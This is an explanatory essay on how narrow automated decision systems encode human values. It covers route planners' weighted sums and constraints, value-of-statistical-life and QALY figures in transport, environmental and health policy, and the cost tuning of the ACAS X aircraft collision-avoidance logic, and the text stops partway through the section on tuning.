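# Encoding a few human values in automated decisions about traffic, finance and healthcare

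## What it means to give a decision system values

A narrow decision system is software that makes or recommends one kind of decision in one domain. Examples include the cockpit unit that issues climb instructions to airline pilots, the controller for a set of traffic lights, the model a bank uses to accept or refuse loans, and the score that ranks patients for a donor lung. Each needs some way to rank its options, though not a general theory of right and wrong. The ranking puts somebody's priorities into effect, such as fewer deaths, shorter waits or equal treatment of applicants. The values a system serves, together with their relative importance, make up its value system.

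Researchers in artificial intelligence treat giving a decision system a few values as an easy case of a much larger problem, building machines whose behaviour fits human values in general. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe the simplest version, in which designers build one system for a particular purpose, context and set of stakeholders and intend it to follow an explicit list of values. Even then, the designers must choose the values, find a measurable proxy for each one because they can't measure it directly, and decide how to combine the proxies when no option is best on all of them.

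### From a word to a number

People can agree on a list of values fairly easily because the words are loose. Noriega and Plaza imagine a city that commissions a traffic-management system. City officials, residents and car manufacturers could all endorse "safety", but Noriega and Plaza expect the word to mean different things to different groups. These differences emerge when someone has to decide whether safety means the number of accidents, their severity, or the number of traffic violations. A system that minimises violations may prioritise different streets from one that minimises deaths.

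Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people use "fairness" to mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal division of the workload in another. In their formal model, a value is only a label until somebody supplies a function that scores every option by how far it promotes that value. A second function, which may differ from person to person, combines the scores for different values into one ranking.

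### Four ways to combine minutes and tolls

A route planner is a simple example of the combining step. Suppose it serves two values, saving time and saving money, and uses predicted minutes and the toll in dollars as proxies, both of which are unusually good. Three roads lead to the destination: an express lane (30 minutes, $8), a bridge (33 minutes, $3) and a back road (40 minutes, free).

The commonest method is the weighted sum. The planner multiplies each quantity by a number, its weight, adds the results and picks the road with the lowest total. A formula of this kind, whose result the system tries to make as small or as large as possible, is an objective function. If a dollar of toll counts as one and a minute counts as some number of dollars, the choice depends entirely on that number:

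| Road | Minutes | Toll | Total at $0.20 a minute | Total at $0.50 a minute | Total at $2.00 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express lane | 30 | $8 | $14.00 | $23.00 | **$68.00** |
| Bridge | 33 | $3 | $9.60 | **$19.50** | $69.00 |
| Back road | 40 | $0 | **$8.00** | $20.00 | $80.00 |

The back road is the best choice at any weight below about 43 cents a minute, the express lane at any weight above about $1.67, and the bridge in between. Commercial route planners work in much the same way. *Toll cost calculation and route optimization*, a guide from the mapping company HERE for programmers who use its software, lists inputs such as tolls, a cost per hour for the driver (a trucker's wage, for instance) and a cost per kilometre for the vehicle.

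A constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, whatever it would gain elsewhere. If the planner must find the quickest road with a toll of at most $5, it picks the bridge. If the limit is $2, it picks the back road. The danger is that no option will meet the limit. In this example, no road gets anyone there in 25 minutes. Valhalla, an open-source routing service, has an optional setting that excludes toll roads. According to the documentation, with this setting on it is "highly plausible that no path will be found".

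Strict priority ranks the values and considers a lower one only when options are equal on every higher one. With time ranked first, the planner takes the express lane even if the toll rises to $80, because the bridge is three minutes slower. Some people may want this, but it is too rigid for most purposes. As Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) point out in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a system that puts safety strictly first can never accept a minimal risk in return for a large saving. They propose slack, a set amount the system may give up on a higher value to do better on a lower one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a slack rule as a traveller might state it: "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". The express lane takes 30 minutes, so this rule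 allows routes of up to 36 minutes, and the planner can take the bridge, which is cheaper.

Slack resembles a constraint, but designers fix a constraint in advance, while the system calculates a slack limit from the best result it can reach. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein count this as an advantage. They prove that, under mild conditions, strict priority with slack always leaves at least one solution, whereas a constraint set too tight can leave none.

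The remaining method, called elicitation, is to learn the weights from people by asking them to compare options or by studying their past choices. It supplies the weights but not the formula that combines them, which is usually a weighted sum. If a driver regularly takes the bridge when all three roads are open, we can infer only that their weight is somewhere between 43 cents and $1.67 a minute. That range is wide, and elicitation has this difficulty in general because many different sets of weights can explain the same behaviour.

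Google has tried this on a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares three planners by how often each reproduced exactly the route a driver had taken. A planner that always proposed the fastest route matched the driver's route on 39% of car trips worldwide. Adding penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads, raised the figure to 43%. Weights learned from about 110 million recorded trips raised it to 50%. The relative improvement over hand-tuning was 15.9% for cars, and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters in the cities where Google tested them, which suggests that drivers care about things the engineers had not written down.

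It is less clear that the learned numbers are values. In Nottingham, Google's map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which nobody ever closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the software fitted their behaviour by attaching a large reward to the gated stretch. The routes improved, but that reward makes up for a mistake in the map and does not show that drivers prefer gated roads. The researchers accept that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers prefer.

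### The exchange rate inside a weighted sum

An exchange rate is how much of one value a system gives up for one unit of another. Every weighted sum with two or more terms contains one, even if its designers never thought about it. If the planner's objective is *a* × minutes + *b* × dollars, one extra minute raises the total by *a*, and a toll lower by *a*/*b* dollars cancels the increase. The planner's exchange rate is therefore *a*/*b* dollars per minute.

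Suppose a design team agrees that time is twice as important as money, without discussing how many dollars an hour is worth, and sets *a* to 2 and *b* to 1. With time measured in minutes, the planner will spend up to $2 to save a minute, or $120 an hour, which is more than most drivers would agree to. If the team had measured time in hours, the same weights would have valued an hour at $2, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the units.

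Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the same warning with a worked example. Their imaginary traveller weights efficiency (time) at 2 and sustainability (fuel) at 1. A city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and a highway takes 2.1 and 1.2. The weighted totals are 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the highway. The lower total wins, so the highway is the better choice even though it is slower and the traveller rates efficiency as the more important value. This follows from the weights, because the highway's extra 0.3 units of time count as much as 0.6 units of fuel, and it saves 0.8.

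Leaving a quantity out also sets an exchange rate. Valhalla lets programmers add a penalty, in seconds, for each toll booth on a route. With the penalty at 300 seconds, the planner passes through a booth only if doing so saves more than five minutes, whatever the booth charges. This prices time at 40 cents a minute at a $2 booth and $2 a minute at a $10 booth. The default penalty is zero, so the planner counts only 15 seconds for the stop itself and will send a driver through an expensive booth to save half a minute. HERE's planner also returns the fastest route by default because, HERE explains, the software assumes a high driver cost. "Fastest route" is therefore a weighted sum in which time outweighs the tolls, not a neutral setting.

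Constraints and strict priorities also imply rates, and they are stranger. Under a $5 limit, the planner will pay $4.99 to save one second but not $5.01 to save an hour. A weighted sum, however, rules out some reasonable compromises. If the bridge took 36 minutes and cost $4, the back road would beat it at any weight below $1 a minute and the express lane would beat it at any weight above 67 cents, so no weight would select the bridge. A $5 limit would select it, as would the rule that allows 20% slack. Wray and colleagues show more generally that priorities with slack can lead to solutions that no set of linear weights reproduces.

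### When the right trade changes

So far the planner has needed one correct price for a minute. Kaj Sotala, who has written on how machines might learn human values, doubts that people have one. Creighton (2019), in *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, reports his example. One person will pay a $5 toll to save five minutes but won't pay $10, so that person values a minute at between $1 and $2. Another always takes the shortest route, whatever it costs. And someone who always takes the longer way to save money will take the shorter one to an emergency room during a heart attack.

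The planner that counts a minute as 50 cents fails this passenger by choosing the bridge, which saves $5 but adds three minutes to the trip during a medical emergency. The planner with a $5 limit makes the same choice. Giving time strict priority works in the emergency but makes the passenger overpay on every ordinary day. Weights learned from the passenger's earlier trips would hardly help, since those trips are unlikely to include a heart attack. Sotala argues that such a formula describes what people choose but not why, so it gives no sign of when another value should take over.

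A milder version of the problem arises in everyday commuting. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020) studied drivers in Los Angeles who could pay a varying toll to leave a congested freeway for a faster lane. In the morning peak, the average driver who paid spent $3.73 to save 4.30 minutes, or about $52 an hour. But comparing trips that saved different amounts of time showed that most of the payment did not grow with the minutes saved. The economists attribute $3.24 of it to urgency, a fixed sum for not being late, and value time itself at only $8.19 an hour. They could observe only drivers who chose to pay, who may well have been in more of a hurry than the rest. An automated planner that set its weight on time by dividing tolls by minutes saved would overvalue time about sixfold on any trip without a deadline.

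One way to read such cases is that the exchange rate changes with circumstances, and designers have to specify when. Wray and colleagues built a model that allows this. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the system puts those roads first, with no slack, and if the driver is alert, it puts travel time first. The other reading is that a value was missing from the list. The commuter wanted to be on time, the heart patient wanted to survive, and "saving time" was a poor stand-in for either. With survival on the list, the planner could keep its everyday price for a minute and still choose the express lane. Under either reading, designers must foresee the circumstance, and the software must be able to detect it.

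How much this objection matters for narrow systems is less clear than the example suggests. Sotala grants that systems then in use had tasks simple enough for researchers to enter the values by hand, and directs the objection mainly at future machines with far more autonomy. A route planner may need only a few exceptions, and a passenger in pain can override it, but a patient on a transplant list cannot override their score.

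### Why "value life" is not yet an instruction

Adding "value life" to the planner's list is an obvious response to the heart attack, but that instruction doesn't specify whose life, how much risk is acceptable, or over what period. A short cut past a school may get the passenger to hospital sooner but put children at greater risk. Every road carries some chance of a fatal crash, so a planner that gave life strict priority would choose the safest road however long it took, and if staying at home were an option, it would never send anyone out. A route with fewer crashes this year may also add exhaust fumes that shorten lives over the next thirty years.

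A route planner that picks a slightly riskier road because it is ten minutes quicker trades some chance of death for time, at a rate that exists even if nobody has calculated it. Governments and health services do calculate such rates, and publish them as sums of money for preventing a death. A designer who finds these sums distasteful can leave them out of the formula, but the system's choices will still imply one.

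A system that makes only one kind of decision should be easier to give values to. It has fewer values to serve and fewer circumstances to foresee, and the people it affects can at least argue about specific numbers. The record of such systems in aviation, road traffic, finance and medicine is evidence of whether that is enough. Can people turn a short list of values into measurable quantities and exchange rates that they will still accept once they see the resulting decisions? Where they could not, was the fault in the values they chose, the proxies, or the way they combined them?

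## Numbers for the value of life: statistical lives and quality-adjusted life years

Public agencies have two established ways of putting a number on life. Transport and environmental agencies mostly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), a sum of money based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Health services mostly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which measures health and has no monetary value unless someone assigns one. In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome (2022) traces both to work that economists began in the 1960s and 1970s, in two traditions that have only recently shown signs of converging.

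### A price for a small risk

Suppose repairing a dangerous road in a city of 100,000 people would lower each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The repair would prevent one death on average, though nobody can know whose. If every resident would pay $100 for it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in that city is $10 million. Dividing one resident's payment by the reduction in risk ($100 ÷ 1/100,000) gives the same answer.

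Economists at the research institute Resources for the Future stress in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that a VSL is not the value of a human life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, so a VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone in the city has agreed to die for that amount. It also does not hold for large risks. A resident who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would hardly accept a 1 in 2 chance for $5 million.

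Economists often study wages to find out what people will pay for a lower risk of death. If roofers run an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year compared with similar workers, and earn $1,000 a year more, they accept danger at a rate of $10 million per expected death. This assumes the workers are otherwise similar, but roofing may also pay more because it is cold, dirty or skilled work, and some roofers may have had no better offer. Purchases of safer cars and bicycle helmets provide similar evidence, with similar problems. Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk, but the money is hypothetical and few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000. According to Resources for the Future, a 2025 OECD review compared 277 studies from 49 countries.

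The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department raises the value each year in line with prices and real incomes.

In an objective function, a VSL works as a weight on the probability of death. If the chance of a fatal crash is 1 in 10 million higher on one road than on another, the extra risk costs $1.42 at the department's figure. A route planner that values a minute at 50 cents should take the riskier road only if it saves at least about three minutes.

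### The price that speed limits imply

People do not always choose as though a death cost $14.2 million. In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and forty states immediately did so. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) used this change to work out how much risk the states had accepted in return for faster journeys.

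Drivers slow down where a road is dangerous, so comparing fast roads with slow ones would not have shown how speed affects deaths. In the raw data, the two show almost no relationship. The economists needed something that changed speeds for a reason other than danger, and the new law did. They compared 21 states that raised the limit and had usable records with seven that kept it at 55, as they explain in a follow-up, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). They also compared rural interstates with other main roads, where states could not raise the limit.

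Speeds rose by about 3.5%, or 2 miles per hour, on the roads with the new limit, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average wage of $12.33 an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat this as an upper limit on the VSL in those states, since a state that valued a life at more than that would have kept the old limit.

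Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the states' price for a life comes to about $3 million today, less than a quarter of the Department of Transportation's. At $14.2 million a death, the trade would make sense only if an hour saved on the road were worth at least $114, more than twice the $52 an hour that hurried Los Angeles commuters paid in Bento and colleagues' study. The 125,000 hours saved for each death add up to a little over 14 years, so a driver who died with 40 years left to live lost far more time than all the others saved.

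The $1.54 million figure was the public's price only if legislators knew what the higher limit would do and voters near the middle of opinion agreed with them. In support of these assumptions, Ashenfelter and Greenstone cite a widely circulated 1984 report on speed and deaths, and note that no state later went back to 55 mph. The figure is also uncertain. Their estimates for single states run from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas, which makes no sense as a price, to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Only three of the 21 were statistically significant, and those three average $2.31 million, against $1.14 million for all 21. If journals had published only the significant results, the VSL would have looked about twice as high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that selective publication has distorted other research on the VSL, which would include the wage studies.

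Researchers also dispute whether the states gave up any lives at all. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, counted deaths across whole states and found that the higher limit reduced fatality rates by 3.4% to 5.1%. One reason they give is that faster interstates draw drivers away from more dangerous roads. If they are right, the states saved both time and lives, so their decision implies no price for either. If a system learned the value of life from this decision, the number would depend on which roads its designers included.

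### Years of life and their quality

A single VSL assigns the same value to every death prevented, whether the person had two years left or sixty. Health services need a finer measure, because most treatments postpone death or relieve illness by differing amounts. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The scores come from surveys. If people consider ten years with an illness as good as seven years in full health, a year with that illness scores 0.7.

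Suppose a new drug for a fatal disease both lengthens life and improves it:

| | Current treatment | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 4 | 5 |
| Health score | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| QALYs | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Cost per patient | £10,000 | £58,000 |

The drug adds 1.5 QALYs and £48,000 in costs, or £32,000 per QALY. This example ignores the discounting that analysts apply to costs and benefits in later years. Whether the drug is good value depends on how much the health service will pay per QALY.

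In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) answers this question when it advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new medicines. Its standard range used to be £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which the drug in the table would have missed. On 1 December 2025, as Britain struck a trade deal with the United States, NICE announced an increase to £25,000 to £35,000, which the drug meets. NICE (2026) confirmed in April that the new range is now in place. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, this was the first formal increase since the institute's foundation in 1999. Inflation had therefore been reducing the real value of the range for a quarter of a century, although nobody had decided to reduce it.

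NICE describes the increase as a way to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, and expects it to lead to three to five more recommended medicines a year. No new finding about the value of health prompted the increase. The change required a direction from the health secretary, and NICE agreed that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends.

NICE accepts different prices per QALY for different treatments. For ultra-rare diseases, it can accept between £100,000 and £300,000, because companies find it hard to develop and test medicines for so few patients. It can also accept a higher price where a disease involves large health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Each exception accounts for considerations that a QALY leaves out by changing the price NICE will accept for one.

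The two measures can give very different values. At £35,000 a year, losing forty years of full health comes to £1.4 million, or around $2 million, while the Department of Transportation would count the same death at $14.2 million. The gap arises partly because a VSL estimates what people would pay for safety out of their own money, whereas NICE's range has to fit a budget in which money spent on one drug is no longer available for other patients' care. A designer who uses either figure should know which of these it represents.

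### Leaving health out of the sum

In January 2026 American newspapers reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and the fine particles that get deep into the lungs (PM2.5). EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which covers a rule on new gas turbines, confirms that the agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". The agency would still estimate emissions in tons and compliance costs in dollars.

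The turbine rule is a small example of how this affects a calculation. It relaxes the limit for one efficient type of turbine, which burns less fuel but emits more nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. EPA assumes that companies will build two to four of these turbines every five years. With two, the rule saves industry about $34 million overall, and estimated nitrogen oxide emissions up to 2032 fall by a total of about 765 tons. With four, it saves $87 million and emissions rise by about 220 tons. The second outcome looks better by $53 million, a total that does not account for the additional 985 tons of pollution.

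Omitting health benefits changes the results more for larger rules. When EPA tightened the national limit for PM2.5 in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032, with as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion. Leaving out the health benefits gives them a weight of zero and turns a net gain of up to $46 billion into a loss of about $0.6 billion, although the policy's effect on health is the same.

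EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision". Analysts often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, even though a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. The agency also considers the effects of already low concentrations especially uncertain. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, in *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026), that not monetizing health effects doesn't mean failing to consider or value them. Axios reported in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that the agency said it would resume monetizing them once its models met "rigorous" standards.

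The complaint about averages is reasonable, but it is a better argument for reporting a wide range of values than for reporting no value. Resources for the Future replies that EPA's software had long produced such ranges, and that the agency still counts compliance costs, which are also uncertain. EPA itself accepts that cleaner air has "clear and well-documented benefits", so neither side believes those benefits are worth zero.

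What EPA did next is hard to reconcile with the promise to consider health in other ways. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion article from August, reports that EPA repeated the omission in rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and that it no longer estimates the number of lives saved. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) supplied some of the missing numbers. It projects 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants, combined with EPA's proposed weakening of vehicle pollution limits. It finds that the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone are worth more than double the savings that EPA estimated.

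A constraint protects a value from this kind of omission. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the 2024 limit on PM2.5 (soot). *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (The Allegheny Front, 2026) reports that the court also ruled that cost should play no part in deciding how much soot is safe. Officials who set the limit may not trade health against money, so the dollar value of a life does not enter the decision.

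### Known and unknown victims

Broome's objection to the VSL, which predates most of the research on it, is that the cost assigned to a death depends on whether anyone knows who will die. Suppose a city plans a tunnel whose construction will kill one of its 100,000 residents, and nobody knows which. If each resident would accept $100 to bear a 1 in 100,000 risk, the death adds $10 million to the cost, and a sufficiently useful tunnel is still worth building. If engineers then learn that the victim will be a woman named Maria, the cost becomes infinite, because no sum would compensate her for certain death. No tunnel could then be worth building, although one person dies either way.

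In *Trying to value a life* (1978), Broome concludes that replacing a death with many small risks of death is "illegitimate". He doesn't think the infinite cost is right either, because it would be wrong to reject an extremely beneficial project automatically. He objects that the method gives two wildly different answers depending on what people know. The city could approve the tunnel today, then judge it infinitely bad tomorrow when it learns the victim's name.

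The economist Michael Jones-Lee replied to the paper in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean* (1979), and the argument has continued since. Defenders of the VSL can argue that people have to decide with the information they have. Before anyone knows who will die, every resident, including Maria, prefers the tunnel and $100 to no tunnel, and people accept similar bargains whenever they drive. This is a good reason to respect the residents' choice about their own risks, but a weaker one for the city to price the death at $10 million, because the city already knows that somebody will die.

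Another reply is that the price is infinite because the city asks what compensation Maria would accept. If it asks what she would pay to be spared, she can offer at most everything she owns, perhaps $300,000. That is far less than the $10 million that 100,000 residents would together pay to remove the same risk, so the method does not always favour known victims. But this does little to defend the method, because the price of the death still depends on whether the victim is known, and now also on Maria's savings.

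The objection matters little for many automated systems, because their designers set the weights years before anyone can tell who will be in danger. It matters more for software that ranks named patients, who may face substantial risks.

### Unequal incomes, bodies and ages

Maria's savings illustrate a wider problem, which is that poor people have less money to spend on safety. If residents of one district would each pay $200 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and residents of another would each pay only $50, their VSLs are $20 million and $5 million. An agency that used both figures would repair roads in the rich district first, and a route planner that used them would send lorries through the poor one.

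There is an argument for using the lower figure for poorer people when they pay for their own protection, because charging a poor household $100 for a repair it values at $50 makes it worse off. This argument does not apply when somebody else pays or creates the danger. The Department of Transportation avoids the problem within the United States by using one average value for everybody.

That solution is less common across borders. In 2023 the EPA revised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and valued lives by willingness to pay without adjusting for income. It relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024) replies that economists discredited this criterion 70 years ago. Broome would multiply each person's payment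 by a weight that reflects how much a dollar matters to them. Finding those weights requires comparing different people's wellbeing, which the criterion was meant to avoid. Broome suggests measuring everything against some good that benefits all people equally.

QALYs don't depend on what patients earn, but they do depend on patients' health, which disabled people have objected to for decades. If a drug gives every patient ten more years of life, a patient who is otherwise in full health gains 10 QALYs, while a patient with a lasting disability that scores 0.7, which the drug does not affect, gains 7. At £35,000 per QALY, the drug is worth £350,000 for the first patient and £245,000 for the second, though each would lose ten years without it. The scores are also questionable because they often come from members of the public imagining a disability, and people who live with one often rate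 their lives higher. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

Defenders reply that NICE judges a treatment for all its patients together and does not choose between individuals. This helps when a few of the patients happen to be disabled, but not when the disease itself disables everyone who has it, because then every added year counts for less. A better defence is that low scores also direct money towards disabled people. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.7 to full health for ten years adds 3 QALYs, but it would add none if life with the disability were already scored at 1.

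Older people lose out because they have fewer years left to gain. Saving a 25-year-old might add 50 QALYs, and saving a 75-year-old 10. Organ-allocation scores that count life-years raise the same difficulty. Favouring the young is easier to defend than favouring people without disabilities. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young may still treat whole lives equally, whereas someone with a lifelong disability is disadvantaged throughout life.

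A single VSL avoids the complaint by ignoring age, though people's own valuations vary with age. The economist Kip Viscusi writes in The Regulatory Review that the VSL is higher at 62 than at 20, partly because older people have more money. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice the adult rate. It returned to one value for all ages in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026).

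A similar fix exists for QALYs. Analysts can count every added year of life as a full year, whatever the patient's health, and use the scores only for treatments that improve health without prolonging life. The disabled patient's ten years then count the same as anyone else's. But a year in severe pain also counts as a full year, so a drug that adds such a year can no longer rank below one that adds a year in good health, even if every patient would choose the second drug.

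## Aircraft collision avoidance: safety against needless alerts

Designers of software that prevents mid-air collisions trade safety against not alerting pilots who are in no danger. They do not have to weigh one person's life against another's, because a collision endangers everyone on both aircraft.

Regulators worldwide require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and takes priority over instructions from air traffic control. TCAS is a last resort if controllers and pilots fail to keep aircraft apart.

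A needless resolution advisory can take an aircraft off its assigned altitude and towards a third aircraft, add to controllers' work, and make pilots slower to trust the next advisory. Such alerts are common. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. About half arise when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility, as the rules allow.

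TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then picks the gentlest advisory that gives enough. Over the decades engineers added many special rules. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody could any longer justify some of them. The latest revision made only a few changes but took nearly six years. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, much of it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. ACAS X engineers assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer works out the advice.

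### From costs to advice

A toy example shows the principle. Suppose a collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, and the system must either alert now or never:

| | Collision risk without alert | Collision risk with alert | Expected cost without alert | Expected cost with alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 3% | 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 | Alert |
| Lower risk | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011 | Stay silent |

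An alert is worthwhile here only if it reduces the risk of collision by more than one percentage point. In the lower-risk case, an alert would make a collision eight times less likely, but the system does not issue one.

A real system can also wait. Suppose the aircraft in the higher-risk case have a 60% chance of drifting safely apart in the next few seconds. If they don't, a later and less effective alert will have a total penalty of 0.02. The average penalty for waiting is then 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, which is lower than the 0.015 for alerting at once. To make this comparison, the designers need the penalty for the best choice at the later moment, which depends on the choices after that.

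ACAS X handles such chains of choices with a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a situation by five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time left until they might meet, and the state of the current advisory. Dividing each variable into steps gives a grid of about 15 million situations. There are eleven possible actions, including issuing no advisory.

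For every situation and action, the model gives the probability of each situation that could follow. In the model, the other aircraft's climb may speed up or slow down at random, and pilots take time to react. The 2013 version uses a delay of five seconds after a first advisory and three after later ones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the delay varies. TCAS was built on firmer assumptions about pilots, which contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, and the software did not reverse its advice to the other crew.

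The computer then solves the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft might meet. At that moment, the cost is 1 if they are too close and 0 otherwise. For each situation one second earlier, the computer takes the immediate cost of each action and adds the average cost of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It records the lowest total and moves back another second. In symbols:

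*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s* with *k* steps left, *C* is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *T* is the probability that *a* leads to situation *s*′. The sum covers every possible *s*′.

The result is a lookup table that lists the expected cost of every available action in every situation. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and the table filled 300 megabytes. The aircraft carries only the finished table. Once a second, its sensors produce a set of possible positions and speeds with a probability for each. The software looks up each action's cost for every possibility, averages those costs weighted by probability, and issues the advisory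 with the lowest average.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the optimised logic may delay an alert until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an early alert might send the pilots the wrong way and then have to be reversed. This delay follows from the penalties and uncertainty in the model, not from a rule an engineer wrote.

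### Four hundred alerts for one near-collision

The safety proxy in ACAS X is the near mid-air collision, which means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Asmar and Kochenderfer's report gives it a cost of 1 and sets the other costs relative to it. The last column below shows how many of each event add up to one near mid-air collision:

| Event | Cost | Number equal to one near mid-air collision |
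|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Reversing an advisory, such as from climb to descend | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 | 111 |
| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Ordering a manoeuvre when the aircraft are over 500 feet apart in altitude | 0.01 | 100 |
| Ordering a manoeuvre when they are over 1,000 feet apart in altitude | 0.03 | 33 |

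These are research values from 2013, and the certified standard may use others. With an alert penalty of 0.0025, a quarter of the figure in the toy example, an alert is worthwhile if it reduces risk by more than 0.25 percentage points. The lower-risk case would then trigger an alert.

The report also assigns a penalty of 1 to some changes of advisory that it lists as prohibited. Avoiding a near mid-air collision reduces the total penalty by at most 1, so such a change can never produce a net reduction, and the penalty works as a constraint. Other limits carry an infinite penalty, which the software adds during flight. One blocks any advisory that conflicts with the advisory already selected by the other aircraft's system, so that the two aircraft don't both climb. Another blocks all resolution advisories close to the ground.

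The system's weights treat one near mid-air collision as equal to 400 alerts, which implies a high price for each alert. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below one in ten. At one in ten, an alert counts as 1/4,000 of a collision. A collision that killed 100 people would cost $1.42 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, so each alert would cost $355,000. That seems far too much for a brief disturbance, though some of it could reflect a safety risk, since pilots who hear too many false alarms may respond badly to a real one. But the ratio was not calculated this way. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that the team settled on the weights after several rounds of tuning, so they are better understood as settings that produced acceptable behaviour than as a considered price for an alert.

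### Tuning the costs by watching the results

Holland and colleagues describe how this tuning worked over fifteen months and nine versions of the logic. The team ran each version on millions of simulated encounters and on more than 100,000 real ones that had set off TCAS. Experts listed the behaviour they disliked, found the costs that caused it, changed them and generated a new table.

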